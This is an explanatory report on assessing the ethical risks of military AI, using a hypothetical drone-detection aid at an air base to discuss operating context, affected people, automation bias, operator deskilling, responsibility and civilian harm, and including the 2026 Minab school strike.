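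In November the Pentagon renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". In its announcement, carried in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the Pentagon promised that existing operational programmes would continue but didn't mention the toolkit. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the redesigned website no longer included basic details about the office's priorities and structure.

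Some teams had trouble using the tools even before the rebrand. A Marine Corps respondent told Congress's auditors that responsible AI tools weren't available in the classified environment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The toolkit was meant to be central to the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reported that in April 2026, CDAO's records still listed 29 of that plan's 64 lines of work as unfinished. An American team can still use SHIELD's questions, but it can't assume that anyone will maintain them or ask to see the answers.

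### Writing down the operating context

Both toolkits include questions about where and how people will use the system. The answers define the operating context, and the system's test results hold only within it. *Implementing dependable AI in defence*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, summarises the British directive as requiring continuous monitoring and reliable performance within this context.

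"Air base protection" is too vague to be useful, because nobody on a night shift could tell whether the aid had left that context. The base needs limits that an operator can check:

- the area that the sensors cover, including any part of the town
- the types of drone in the test recordings, and any types the engineers never tried
- the wind, rain and visibility in which the tests took place
- the number of operators on shift, their training, and the time they have for each alert
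- the other information they can see, such as a camera feed and the list of known flights
- the connected equipment, from radar to road barriers and guns
- what the operators do when conditions go outside these limits.

The list should also include the mix of objects in the sky. If a spring migration doubles the number of birds, operators will have roughly twice as many false alerts to reject, even if the aid's error rate stays at 4%. Engineers who track only the error rate could correctly report no change and miss this extra work.

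### Writing down every mode

For each mode, the team records what the aid does by itself, what the operator must do, how long the operator has to do it, and what happens if the operator does nothing. It also records who can change the mode and how the display shows which mode is active. The team later uses these notes to analyse function allocation.

The entry for what happens when the operator does nothing shows how much the modes differ. Suppose that, in each mode, the aid wrongly flags a light aircraft while the operator is distracted by a telephone call. In the advise mode, nobody acts on the alert. In act on approval, the gun does not fire because nobody has approved it. In act unless stopped, the aid fires at the aircraft.

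The UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that in December 2025 Alex Blanchard, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argued that false information from a decision-support system causes harm only if a person accepts it as true and acts on it. The safeguards should therefore help users to challenge, correct or disregard the output. This reasoning fits the advise mode well but not act unless stopped, where a person who never accepted the alert may have run out of time to stop the action. A team that described the aid only as a decision-support system would choose the wrong safeguards for that mode.

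The team should also describe modes that the base doesn't plan to use, because a commander under attack may switch one on.

### Finding the people who are easily missed

Teams usually remember the operator and the commander. They can find the other people affected by following the system through its life cycle. Before deployment, data labellers mark thousands of recordings as "drone" or "bird", and some of the recordings may show attacks. Later, maintainers climb the sensor masts and work beside a gun that software can fire. A description that begins when an operator looks at a screen leaves out both groups.

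Assessors can trace the consequences of a single alert to find more people the system affects. An alert closes the road, which stops a bus, a delivery driver and an ambulance. An alarm at night wakes the families who live on the base. If the base also sends its alerts to an allied headquarters, allied troops may act on them without knowing how often the alerts are wrong.

Tracing the aid's mistakes can also identify people it affects. The 39 false alerts each month concern real objects, some of them aircraft flown by people such as a teenager with a hobby drone, a farmer inspecting crops, or a visiting allied crew whose flight is missing from the list. These people don't use the aid and may not know it exists, but in two of its modes it can fire at their aircraft.

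The table is a first draft for the drone aid. It lists possible effects, which the team still has to investigate.

| People | Contact with the aid | Possible benefit | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators and commander | Judge alerts and answer for the result | Earlier warning; less time watching screens | Over-reliance, fatigue, blame for errors they had no time to catch |
| Other base staff | Take shelter or stop work after an alarm | Protection from attack | Lost time; ignoring alarms after many false ones |
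| Maintainers | Repair and restart the sensors, software and gun | Safer work, if the aid can be locked while they are near it | Injury if the gun fires during a repair |
| Data labellers | Mark the training recordings | Paid work | Distress from footage of attacks |
| Allied troops and visiting aircrew | Fly nearby or receive the alerts | Shared warning | Fire at a friendly aircraft; action on a false alert |
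| Families of base staff | Live within range of alarms and attacks | Protection from attack | Broken sleep, fear |
| Townspeople | Live beside the road and under the line of fire | Fewer attacks nearby, perhaps | Debris, closed roads, recording by the sensors |
| Patients and ambulance crews | Need the road at short notice | Protection from attack | Delayed treatment |
| Owners of harmless drones and light aircraft | Appear as tracked objects | Faster recognition as harmless | Lost property, questioning, injury to a pilot |
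| People who launch hostile drones | Are the targets of the response | None intended | Injury or death, which may be an intended military effect |

A list of physical injuries would have missed several of these harms. One framework that the Software Engineering Institute reviewed counts lost time and loss of control as categories of harm, and the closed road involves both.

Some of these people will be hard to consult. Base staff can't show residents a classified sensor, and they won't interview hostile drone pilots. CDAO advises teams to find someone who can represent a group they can't reach. An emergency planner from the ambulance service could explain how a ten-minute closure affects patients without learning how the sensors work. A base officer guessing at residents' concerns would be a much weaker substitute, particularly if that officer wants the aid approved.

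### What a narrow scope does to the later steps

Suppose the team defines the aid's purpose as helping operators detect drones, and lists only operators and commanders as affected. The benefit is that the aid detects 19 out of 20 drones, and the drawback is that operators spend time on 39 false alerts, so the ethical risk looks low.

If the project scores low, it doesn't go on to stage 2 of the British toolkit, where the team would have to consult specialists and stakeholders. The ambulance service could have told the team about the road, but the team has no reason to ask unless it already suspects a problem. Dstl's training card reduces this danger by advising teams to identify stakeholders soon after they answer the five questions, though that only works if the team looks beyond its own users.

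The omission then carries through the rest of the assessment, even if everyone after the first step does their job properly. The trials measure detection and workload. The approver, who may be quite junior because the rating is low, sees good results on both. After deployment, the base logs alerts but not road closures, so its monitoring shows nothing wrong.

A narrow scope can also distort the design. Suppose a more sensitive setting would catch the twentieth drone but double the false alerts to about 78 a month. A team that counts only the operator's time would see this as a good trade. If the team also counts the effects on the town, it has to weigh the one extra detection against more road closures and, in the firing modes, 39 more occasions each month when the aid prepares to shoot at something harmless. The more sensitive setting might still be right, since one drone can kill many people.

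The aid's output may also reach more people than the team expects. At the December 2025 meeting, members of the British panel warned that decision aids used in the work leading up to targeting can have an "invisible" but significant influence on later decisions. If the base stores its alerts and an intelligence unit uses them to identify suspicious houses, a false alert over someone's garden could affect that household months later. A team that describes only how the operator uses the aid will miss this, so it needs to ask who else receives the data.

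A scope can also be too wide. Nearly everyone has some connection to an air base, and the ministry is already short of people qualified to do this work. Dstl designed its toolkit to be proportionate, and a team can reasonably leave out remote or trivial effects. The team should record which groups it excludes and why. For example, if it excludes townspeople because the aid only advises, a reviewer can check that reason, which will no longer be true if someone changes the aid's mode.

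## Assessing effects on operators and other personnel

Some effects on personnel depend on how they use the system, including whether they trust it too much or too little. Others affect people who use it exactly as instructed, or who can't use it because it doesn't work for them. The assessors consider these effects for each group on their list, including maintainers and job applicants as well as operators.

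### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Psychologists call it an error of commission when an operator approves fire on a light aircraft because the drone aid flagged it, and an error of omission when an operator misses a hostile drone because the aid gave no alert. In the illustrative month, the aid raises about 58 alerts and raises no alert for the other 942 objects. One of those 942 is a hostile drone, which operators will miss if they stop watching between alerts.

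The same figures can lead operators into the opposite mistake of dismissing alerts too readily. Because most alerts are false, an operator who dismissed every one would usually be right, but would let through every drone the aid had detected.

Over-reliance was a problem before the current generation of AI. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents to an error in an automated aid combined with an established habit of leaving the system on its automated settings.

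Earlier experiments on automation bias had mostly used small American samples. For a survey in 2022, Horowitz and Kahn recruited 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft with some features hidden belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, which the researchers attributed at random to an AI or a human analyst and described as extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their answer.

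People with the least background in AI switched their answers about 20% of the time after receiving AI advice. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who know something about AI but not its limits. The differences are modest, and the sample included few experts, with only 25 people answering both quiz questions about AI correctly. Switching was not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right.

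Horowitz and Kahn defended using the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel would do this task, and that there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. Kahn and colleagues tested that assumption in May 2025 by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and comparing the results with those of 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Counting only trials where the advice was wrong, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the rates were about 8% and 18%.

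The cadets also switched their answers almost twice as often when a source was described as extensively tested, which is an appropriate reason to switch. Whether the source was human or AI made little difference to them. The comparable civilians responded to neither factor. Kahn and colleagues can't show that military training caused the difference, because the cadets were volunteers who knew more about AI and answered three years after the civilians.

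The same experiment probably overstates under-reliance on AI. The researchers reported that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would be severe under-reliance, but they counted advice as followed only if a participant changed an answer. Their 516 cadet trials almost exactly match the number expected if they had included every easy round with AI advice, so the total seems to include cadets who were right from the start and had no reason to switch.

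Better evidence of reluctance comes from Israel. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI targeting aid and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the aid, especially when heavy collateral damage was expected. More detailed information closed the gap, and the team found no evidence of automation bias, Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). He also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. One that matters a good deal to an assessor is that willingness to approve a strike is different from being right about it, so caution towards the aid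 is a fault only if the aid's recommendation was sound.

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes an Australian experiment that compared decisions with the right answer. Eighty-one trainee officers played a gunner protecting colleagues. Each watched 12 clips of a person approaching and had to shoot or hold fire. Some clips carried a text label like those produced by object-recognition software, which could be correct or wrong. The labels made no significant difference. The researchers darkened and blurred the footage for the last 27 participants, and the labels still had no significant effect, though 27 people are too few to rule out a modest one.

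The trainees ignored the labels even though many of their own decisions were wrong. In one set of clips, the person held either a rifle or an oddly shaped camera. When the footage was clear and the person wore military clothing, trainees had an estimated chance of deciding correctly of about 94% for the rifle and 32% for the camera, so most would have shot a person holding a camera. Correct labels did not significantly improve their decisions. Most trainees also felt sure they had decided correctly, even when they hadn't.

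Language models are harder to assess because they can supply a fluent argument along with the answer. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment with questions from the American law school admission test, in which a model's help improved people's accuracy by 10%. When the researchers set the model's answers so that half were wrong, people working with it were 4% less accurate than the model alone. The paper also cites research that found people tend to overestimate a model's accuracy when it explains itself. In the Israeli experiments, more information made personnel more willing to accept the aid's advice, which helps only when the advice is good. A project team that lists "explanations" as a safeguard should therefore have to show that they lead operators to reject more wrong outputs. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the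 most effective designs made people check the output independently. At the air base, the operator could be required to look at a camera view before approving fire.

The military studies are closer to the base's situation than the 2022 survey, but they still leave out much of the job. The cadets finished their survey in a median of 12 minutes, and the Australian session lasted about 20 minutes. The cadets' task also couldn't produce an error of omission, because participants always had to identify the aircraft themselves before any advice appeared. Hepworth and colleagues argue that some civilian findings carry over to military work with little change, while others do not hold under combat stress, injury, broken communications or the death of a team leader. Searching farmland for weeds is similar enough to surveillance for the lessons to transfer, but robotic surgery in a field hospital is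 much less like robotic surgery in a civilian one.

Assessors should ask for two separate figures from trials with the base's own operators: how often they accept a wrong alert, and how often they reject a right one. Asking operators whether they trust the aid is a poor substitute. The West Point cadets scored slightly higher than civilians on trust in AI, but followed its wrong advice less than half as often. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), which surveyed officers at American war colleges about what shapes their trust in AI, is still useful for understanding attitudes.

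### Workload and loss of awareness

Fifty-eight alerts a month is about one for each twelve-hour shift. The operator therefore spends most of the shift waiting, and people are bad at staying alert for rare events. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, points out that giving a machine the tasks it does well can create new weaknesses in the people who supervise it, including lapses of vigilance. During a real attack, the same operator could face a dozen alerts in one minute. Average workload would look comfortable but describe neither situation, so assessors should record workload separately for the quietest hours and the busiest minutes. They should also ask what else the operator has to do, because if the aid saves time, somebody will probably fill it with other duties.

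Speed creates a different kind of load. The American admiral Brad Cooper, quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) in *Beyond Targeting*, wrote that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot, but that AI tools can turn processes that took hours or even days into seconds. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that human judgement may become a formality if recommendations arrive faster than people can question them. For the drone aid, the assessors can compare the time an operator needs to check the camera and the flight list with the time available before a drone arrives. If the check takes 40 seconds and the drone is 20 seconds away, the operator cannot finish the check in time.

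Operators may also lose track of what the aid isn't showing them. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes an experiment in which some flight crews had automated cues and others had only a paper checklist. When the cues were wrong, the crews that had them made more of the corresponding errors and talked less with each other before acting. A base may put two people on shift so that one can catch the other's mistakes, but this won't work if both rely on the same cue without discussing it.

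To judge whether operators are keeping up with the situation, an assessor can watch whether they still discuss doubtful tracks and know which mode the AI aid is in. The assessor can also ask what they would do if the screen went blank. Operators who have kept up can say roughly what was in the sky and where it was heading.

### Loss of skill

Before they had the AI aid, the operators had to judge every object themselves. With it, they may look closely only at the objects it flags. They would then lose most of their practice at recognising birds and aircraft, and recruits who join later may never get that practice. The base will need that skill when jamming or a software fault disables the aid.

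To assess whether a drone-detection aid will erode operators' skills, the team lists the tasks that people will stop doing, marks those they would have to resume in an emergency, and decides how they will stay able to do them. Operators could work regular shifts without the aid, but they may miss drones that it would have caught, so a simulator might be better. Either way, the base can later check whether unaided skills have declined by comparing them with its figures from before the aid was introduced.

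Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues extend the concern to ethical judgement, and call its erosion "moral deskilling". They argue that deciding whether to use force is a skill that weakens without practice, and that people who hand over enough of these decisions may eventually be unable to do anything except follow the system. The argument is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it, and a 20-minute session could hardly have done so. Assessors can at least find out which operators will still make difficult decisions themselves, since an operator who spends a year approving the system's recommendations gets little practice at refusing them.

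### Psychological harm

An operator who makes a wrong decision about force can suffer moral injury, the term military psychologists use for the lasting distress that can follow when people do, or fail to prevent, something that violates their own moral beliefs. An operator who approves fire on someone who turns out to be a visiting pilot may suffer it even if an inquiry finds no fault.

Relying on a machine can reduce that distress. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people defer to a system partly because doing so spreads the responsibility and spares them guilt. This makes operators' wellbeing difficult to interpret. They may feel less anxious with the aid because it has made their work safer and clearer, or because they no longer feel that the decisions are theirs. The second reason would be a warning sign of over-reliance, even if operators welcome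 the relief.

This part of the assessment should also cover the more ordinary harms already on the team's list, such as broken sleep and data labellers' distress. If the aid records every decision, operators may feel that their superiors are constantly watching them. The team should examine shift length, exposure to distressing footage and the support available after an incident. Medical staff should help with this work, and personnel need a way to report distress without risking their next posting.

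### Changed jobs and training

AI could take over routine work and leave people free for the decisions that need them, but whether this happens depends on what managers do with the time saved. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes military and civilian users spending more time on strategic choices, such as compliance with the law of war, but only "in a perfect world". Bode notes that many armed forces, including Britain's, struggle to recruit and retain people and see AI as a possible way to fill the gaps. Managers at an air base with such shortages will be tempted to cut a post from the night shift. If they do, the assessment must cover the smaller crew, because trials with two operators reveal little about how one would cope.

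A system that greatly reduces the staff needed can also remove the jobs in which people learned the trade. When the reduction is as sharp as Maven's was for American targeting, an assessor would want to know where the displaced staff will go and where future senior analysts will gain experience.

Training has to cover how the system fails as well as how to operate it. The 2022 survey suggests that a little knowledge of AI may increase reliance before more knowledge reduces it. Horowitz and Kahn measured general background, not training courses, so this is only a reason for caution about one-hour briefings. The West Point result is more encouraging, since the cadets adjusted their reliance to what they heard about testing. For the drone aid, the most useful fact to teach is that most alerts are false, which operators are unlikely to guess from the supplier's detection figure.

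### Unfair exclusion and the sensor helmet

A system can harm people by not working for them. *Case Studies*, which King's College London prepared for Dstl, uses training cases to show how a structured assessment can bring out ethical risks. One case concerns a helmet with internal sensors that link the wearer's brain activity to an AI system, so that one person can coordinate several pieces of military equipment at once. The case isn't evidence that British forces have used such a helmet.

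The team in the case works through the Dstl toolkit and expects few privacy problems, because the helmet's data stay in a closed system apart from some anonymised records for training and audit. The helmet is not invasive and is meant to improve performance, so the medical devices regulator is unlikely to be involved.

The team's first serious concern is that the helmet could overwhelm the wearer with too much information, since it can use sight, touch and the neural link together. This would harm the wearer and weaken their control over the equipment. The team brings in specialists, tests different combinations of signals and prepares training for operators and their instructors.

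A second problem is that the sensors don't work on people who have both freckles and the gene variant associated with red hair. The testers noticed this early and largely stopped including such people, so they were missing from the test data. Nobody raised the problem because the combination is not a legally protected characteristic. No alternative sensor material is available.

The armed forces in the case decide to proceed, judging that the urgent military need outweighs the unfairness. They consult specialists and military stakeholders on how to protect the careers of people who can't wear the helmet, and they introduce safeguards for promotion. Examiners must sample personnel data over time to check whether the safeguards work. Operators are assessed at fixed points for sensory and mental load, and medical and training staff receive the findings.

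The decision to proceed is defensible if the need is as great as the case assumes, but the testing is harder to defend because the testers left out the people for whom the helmet failed. This made the results look better and removed the evidence that the helmet excluded people. An assessor can catch this by asking for a list of everyone who dropped out of the trials or never entered them, with the reason for each. The list of protected characteristics is too narrow for this purpose because it would miss people who are left-handed, very small or dependent on glasses.

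The career safeguards need an equally concrete check. If work with the helmet becomes the usual route to command, a rule against discrimination won't help much, because promotion boards will keep choosing people with experience that some of their colleagues can't get. The examiners would need to compare promotion rates over several years. If few people are excluded, even a serious disadvantage could be hard to distinguish from chance, so the examiners should also look at individual careers.

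### Consent and privacy

IMCA's *Two deaths of military divers* (2020) records that a British military diver died during training in March 2018 after he stopped responding to lifeline signals. A system that detected sooner that a diver was in trouble could save lives. *Remote Monitoring of Military Divers*, another teaching case, concerns a system that tracks a diver's body and performance and warns the diver or a remote observer when the diver's decision-making deteriorates.

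The difficult question is whether the system should then begin bringing the diver to the surface, alert others in the water, or leave the choice to a person elsewhere. The team in the case proposes that each diver agree before an operation whether a person, the AI or both will monitor them, and whether the monitor may take over if the diver can no longer decide. The team worries that people will soon assume consent simply because everyone wears the equipment. It therefore suggests a physical check whenever the equipment has a new user or starts a new session, with random sampling of the records.

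Consent is complicated in an organisation where people follow orders. *What does "informed consent" mean?*, a companion card, takes its conditions from medicine. The person must be able to decide, have the relevant information, understand it and choose freely. Service personnel give up some freedom when they enlist, and details of the technology may be secret. Rank adds pressure, since a diver may agree in order to please a commander. The card advises informing people as fully as possible and offering a real choice where one is feasible. Assessors can test whether the choice is real by finding out what happens to a diver who refuses. If refusal means losing a place on the team, a signed form is weak evidence that the diver consented freely.

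Privacy also depends on what happens to the data afterwards. A sensor reading used to save a diver's life could later end their career if it goes to a medical board. The force may have good reason to stop an unfit diver from diving, but it should tell divers beforehand who can see the data and for what purposes. Otherwise, some will look for ways to defeat the sensors, which will reduce the safety benefit.

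Applicants to the armed forces are in a weaker position still, because a candidate who objects to a screening tool may have no alternative except to withdraw. *Armed Forces Recruitment* is a teaching case about one such tool, which screens candidates on factors such as fitness, cognitive ability and psychological resilience. Similar tools are already in civilian use, and Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, has audited some of their providers. Its *AI in recruitment outcomes report* found that many of them monitored accuracy and bias, but that there was room for improvement in how they complied with the law and managed privacy risks. For a military tool, assessors should establish which data the job requires, how long the force will keep rejected applicants' records, and whether a candidate can have a person review the application.

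### Responsibility without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

The drone aid's act-unless-stopped mode could easily put an operator in that position. Suppose the aid announces that it will fire at a light aircraft and gives the operator eight seconds to stop it. The operator reaches for the flight list but runs out of time, and the gun fires. The log will record that a trained person was present and didn't press "stop", but it may not record that the commander chose the mode, that the supplier set the threshold, or that nobody could have completed the check in eight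 seconds.

Bode argues that placing a person at the end of the process can create only the appearance of control. It also draws attention away from earlier decisions, such as how to prepare the data. Kahn and colleagues argue that if standard procedures require personnel to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, senior decision-makers are responsible for the resulting mistakes, which are not evidence of an individual operator's bias.

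Fear of blame also affects how people use the system. If an operator who overrides a correct alert faces an inquiry, while one who follows a wrong alert can blame the machine, most operators will learn to follow alerts. Disciplinary practice can therefore cause over-reliance even when the display and training are good. It can also encourage operators to disregard alerts, if only those who fire have to explain themselves.

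For each mode, the assessors should record who would be held responsible for a wrong shot. They then check whether that person has the time, information, training and authority to prevent it. If any of these is missing, the base can lengthen the countdown, improve the display or restrict the mode. If it can do none of these things, responsibility should rest with the officer who authorises the mode, and that officer should know this before signing.

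### Recording the benefits

An assessment that lists only harms would give the approver a distorted picture. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious Safe and Responsible* (2022) says there is a strong case for AI where it would be "demonstrably beneficial or result in a more ethical outcome". The most obvious benefit to personnel is removal from danger. The gunner in the Australian scenario sits in a protected shelter 500 metres from the checkpoint, and Bode quotes an American description of human-machine teams as a way for soldiers to "offload risk". Less dramatic benefits include fewer hours at a screen and placing recruits in jobs that suit them.

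The word "demonstrably" means that evidence is required, and the team should examine benefits as closely as harms. For each benefit, it should record who gains, how it will measure the gain against a baseline without the aid, and what could cancel the gain. Three entries for the drone aid might look like this.

| Benefit | Who gains | Measure, with and without the aid | What could cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
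| Fewer people at exposed observation posts | Observers | Hours spent outdoors under threat | More repair visits to the sensor masts |
| Less time watching screens | Operators | Hours of continuous watching in a shift | Extra duties or a smaller crew |
| Earlier warning of attack | Everyone on the base | Time available to reach shelter | Staff who ignore alarms after too many false ones |

An AI system often benefits some personnel and disadvantages others. If new sensors allow two observers to leave an exposed roof but require a maintainer to climb a mast every week, the observers are safer and the maintainer is in more danger. The record should show both changes, because a single total for "risk to personnel" could fall while the maintainer's job became more dangerous.

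## Assessing effects on civilians and other people outside the force

Most people on the drone aid's list of affected parties will never use it. An assessor can time operators' decisions in a trial, but can't do that with ambulance patients, a teenager flying a hobby drone or the person who launches a hostile one. To assess effects on these people, British teams use the concept of human security, which is the safety and welfare of individuals and communities, as distinct from the security of the state.

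### The human security factors

In JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence tells teams to consider "seven factors" of human security but lists eight. The list comes from the ministry's *Human Security in Defence* (2024), which counts them as "seven plus one". The first seven come from a 1994 United Nations development report, and the ministry added information as the eighth so that planners would consider the effects of false and malicious information. Two training cards prepared with Dstl, *What does Human Centricity mean in the context of AI development* and *What does it mean to assess and consider Human Centricity*, number only the original seven, so a team that works down either list will skip the eighth.

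| Factor | What the team asks | Example | Where it rarely matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal or physical | Could people suffer avoidable injury or violence? | The drone aid fires at a light aircraft and debris hits a house | Software that sorts invoices |
| Political | Could it weaken basic rights or free expression? | Software that scans social media for threats to a base flags peaceful protesters | Engine maintenance |
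| Economic | Could people lose income or quality of life? | A convoy planner keeps closing the road to a market | Flight simulators |
| Cultural or community | Could it damage heritage or divide communities? | An image classifier that has never seen a local shrine labels it a warehouse | Stock control |
| Health | Could people fall ill, or lose access to care? | An alert closes the road and delays an ambulance | Document search |
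| Food | Could people lose access to food or water, or be unable to afford it? | A supply planner buys so much local grain that prices rise | Drone warning |
| Environmental or climate | Could it damage land, air or water, or use a lot of energy? | A large language model uses heavy computing power for routine paperwork | Small models on existing equipment |
| Informational | Could people lose access to information, or receive something false? | A translation model garbles an evacuation warning | Engine diagnostics |

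JSP 936 only summarises the factors, and the summary can mislead. It describes health as preventing illness through "maintenance of healthy lifestyle", which could lead teams to overlook harms such as a delayed ambulance. The full policy includes access to health services, so teams should work from that.

Few systems need a long answer on all eight factors, and some will be irrelevant to a project, according to the training cards. Physical harm, health and lost income cover nearly everything likely to go wrong in the town with the drone aid. Food and heritage probably need a sentence each. But the Ministry of Defence warns that the factors depend on each other. If the road closes every market day, the traffic delays reduce stallholders' income, and then people who can't shop elsewhere have trouble getting food.

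Some effects also appear late and reach people with no visible connection to the system. *What does it mean to assess and consider Human Centricity* mentions domestic violence, which may become more likely if using a system harms the operator over the long term. An assessor who only mapped the area around the base would not identify the operator's partner as someone who could be affected.

### Intended military effect and wider harm

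The Ministry of Defence wants effects to be as positive as possible, even for targets of military action, although paragraph 55 of JSP 936 distinguishes intended military effects from harm. For the drone aid, destroying a hostile drone is an intended effect, while damage from debris falling through a roof is wider harm.

Without this separation, hardly any weapon could pass. But it gives a lot of power to whoever writes the intended effect. If the team writes "neutralise the threat", that arguably includes the death of the person who launched the drone. The narrower wording "stop the drone reaching the base" doesn't include that death, so the team has to explain why jamming the drone or arresting the person wouldn't be enough. The team should settle the wording before it sees any results, and make it as narrow as the military purpose allows.

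Military necessity, distinction, proportionality and dignity each give some idea of what a positive effect on a target could be, though proportionality is of very little benefit to the target.

Necessity permits only the force that a legitimate military purpose requires. The drone aid makes a targeted person safer if its earlier warning gives the guards time to jam a drone instead of firing at its operator. How much force is necessary also depends on the stakes. The training card contrasts a last-ditch defence of the home nation with a humanitarian operation, where the political aim is to preserve life. A firing threshold chosen for national defence of that kind would be far too permissive for a humanitarian operation, so the assessor should find out who is responsible for changing it.

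Distinction requires forces to tell lawful targets from civilians and to attack only the lawful targets. This is the easiest of the four to measure. In its firing modes, the aid prepares to shoot at about 39 harmless objects a month, and somebody must notice each mistake to prevent an attack. A trial can count how often operators notice these mistakes.

*Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) summarises the legal rule of proportionality as requiring that unintended harm to civilians not be excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage. The training card uses "proportionality" more loosely, to mean keeping unnecessary harm low, so a team should record which sense it is using. The legal test applies to one attack at a time, so a force could pass it on every attack and still kill more civilians in total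 because AI lets it attack more often. The balance in paragraph 55 is better suited to finding that increase because it compares the benefit of using AI with all the wider harm, but showing that the benefit is greater is only recommended (a "should").

Dignity is the hardest to define. *What does Human Centricity mean in the context of AI development* requires respect for everyone the system affects, including targets. With AI, people often take this to mean that a person should have thought about the decision to kill someone and not just accepted a score. A sceptic can reply that killing someone with artillery shows them no respect either, and that most targets would care more about surviving than about being respected. That is a good reason not to choose a less accurate system for the sake of dignity. But if an operator can explain an attack only by saying that the system flagged the man,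 it is doubtful that anyone applied the principles of necessity or distinction either.

Nobody represents the people who may be targeted, or those who live nearby, when defence weighs ethical risk against military need. The project team proposes the balance and its superiors approve it. The Responsible AI Senior Officer must make sure that somebody identifies and manages any trade-off between the two.

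The training card suggests asking whether the system enhances human life and wellbeing, whether its consequences outweigh the ethical drawbacks, and what the motive for introducing it is. The card counts favourable answers to all three questions as a strong argument for the system if no better alternative exists. Most weapons will fail the first question from the target's point of view, and the card has no rule for mixed answers. A team could at least appoint someone from outside the project to argue the target's case, and record the team's reply.

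### How human-AI interaction affects civilians

Experiments on over-reliance measure how often people accept wrong advice. For civilians, it matters just as much how often people receive it.

Suppose a hypothetical targeting cell checks ten targets a day and wrongly approves 2% of them, or one every five days. If AI lets it check 100 a day and halves the error rate to 1%, it will wrongly approve one target every day, five times as many as before. The change might still be justified if the extra strikes shortened the war, but somebody would have to show that they did. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official quoted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), thinks leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

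A faster pace also leaves less time for each check. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war against Iran, with help from Maven. Spending one hour checking each target within that day would have taken about 42 analysts working without a break. Planners had probably prepared many of the targets in advance, so this doesn't show how long anyone spent on them. But for a planned system, an assessor can multiply the expected number of targets by the time a proper check takes and compare the result with the staff time available.

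Even a correct detection can lead to civilian deaths. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an attack in the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, during the American raid on the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. If his account is right, Maven was correct that there was a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was about who was inside. The detection would therefore have counted as a success in a test of vehicle detection.

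Detection accuracy can also vary sharply with conditions. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures are too old to describe the system now, but they are a good reason to ask for results in bad weather as well as an average.

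Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that simply copies existing military tasks can produce such errors faster. Lewis said that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them. A buyer of the drone aid could ask for a map of schools and ambulance routes, an on-screen date for each record, and a warning when two sources disagree.

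### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that an American airstrike with two cruise missiles had killed 157 people, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). O'Connor gives 156 dead, while Iranian health officials cited by ProPublica put the number above 165. The UN mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

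The Pentagon had not published the findings of its own inquiry by 26 November. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military almost immediately had evidence that the site of the school had been struck.

Outdated intelligence is the best-supported explanation. News reports in March said a preliminary military investigation had found that the United States was responsible and had relied on old targeting data. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that this showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, a duty that applies with or without AI. Under British policy, forces should also explore all reasonable options before attacking a school that an enemy is using, but this safeguard only helps if they know the building is a school.

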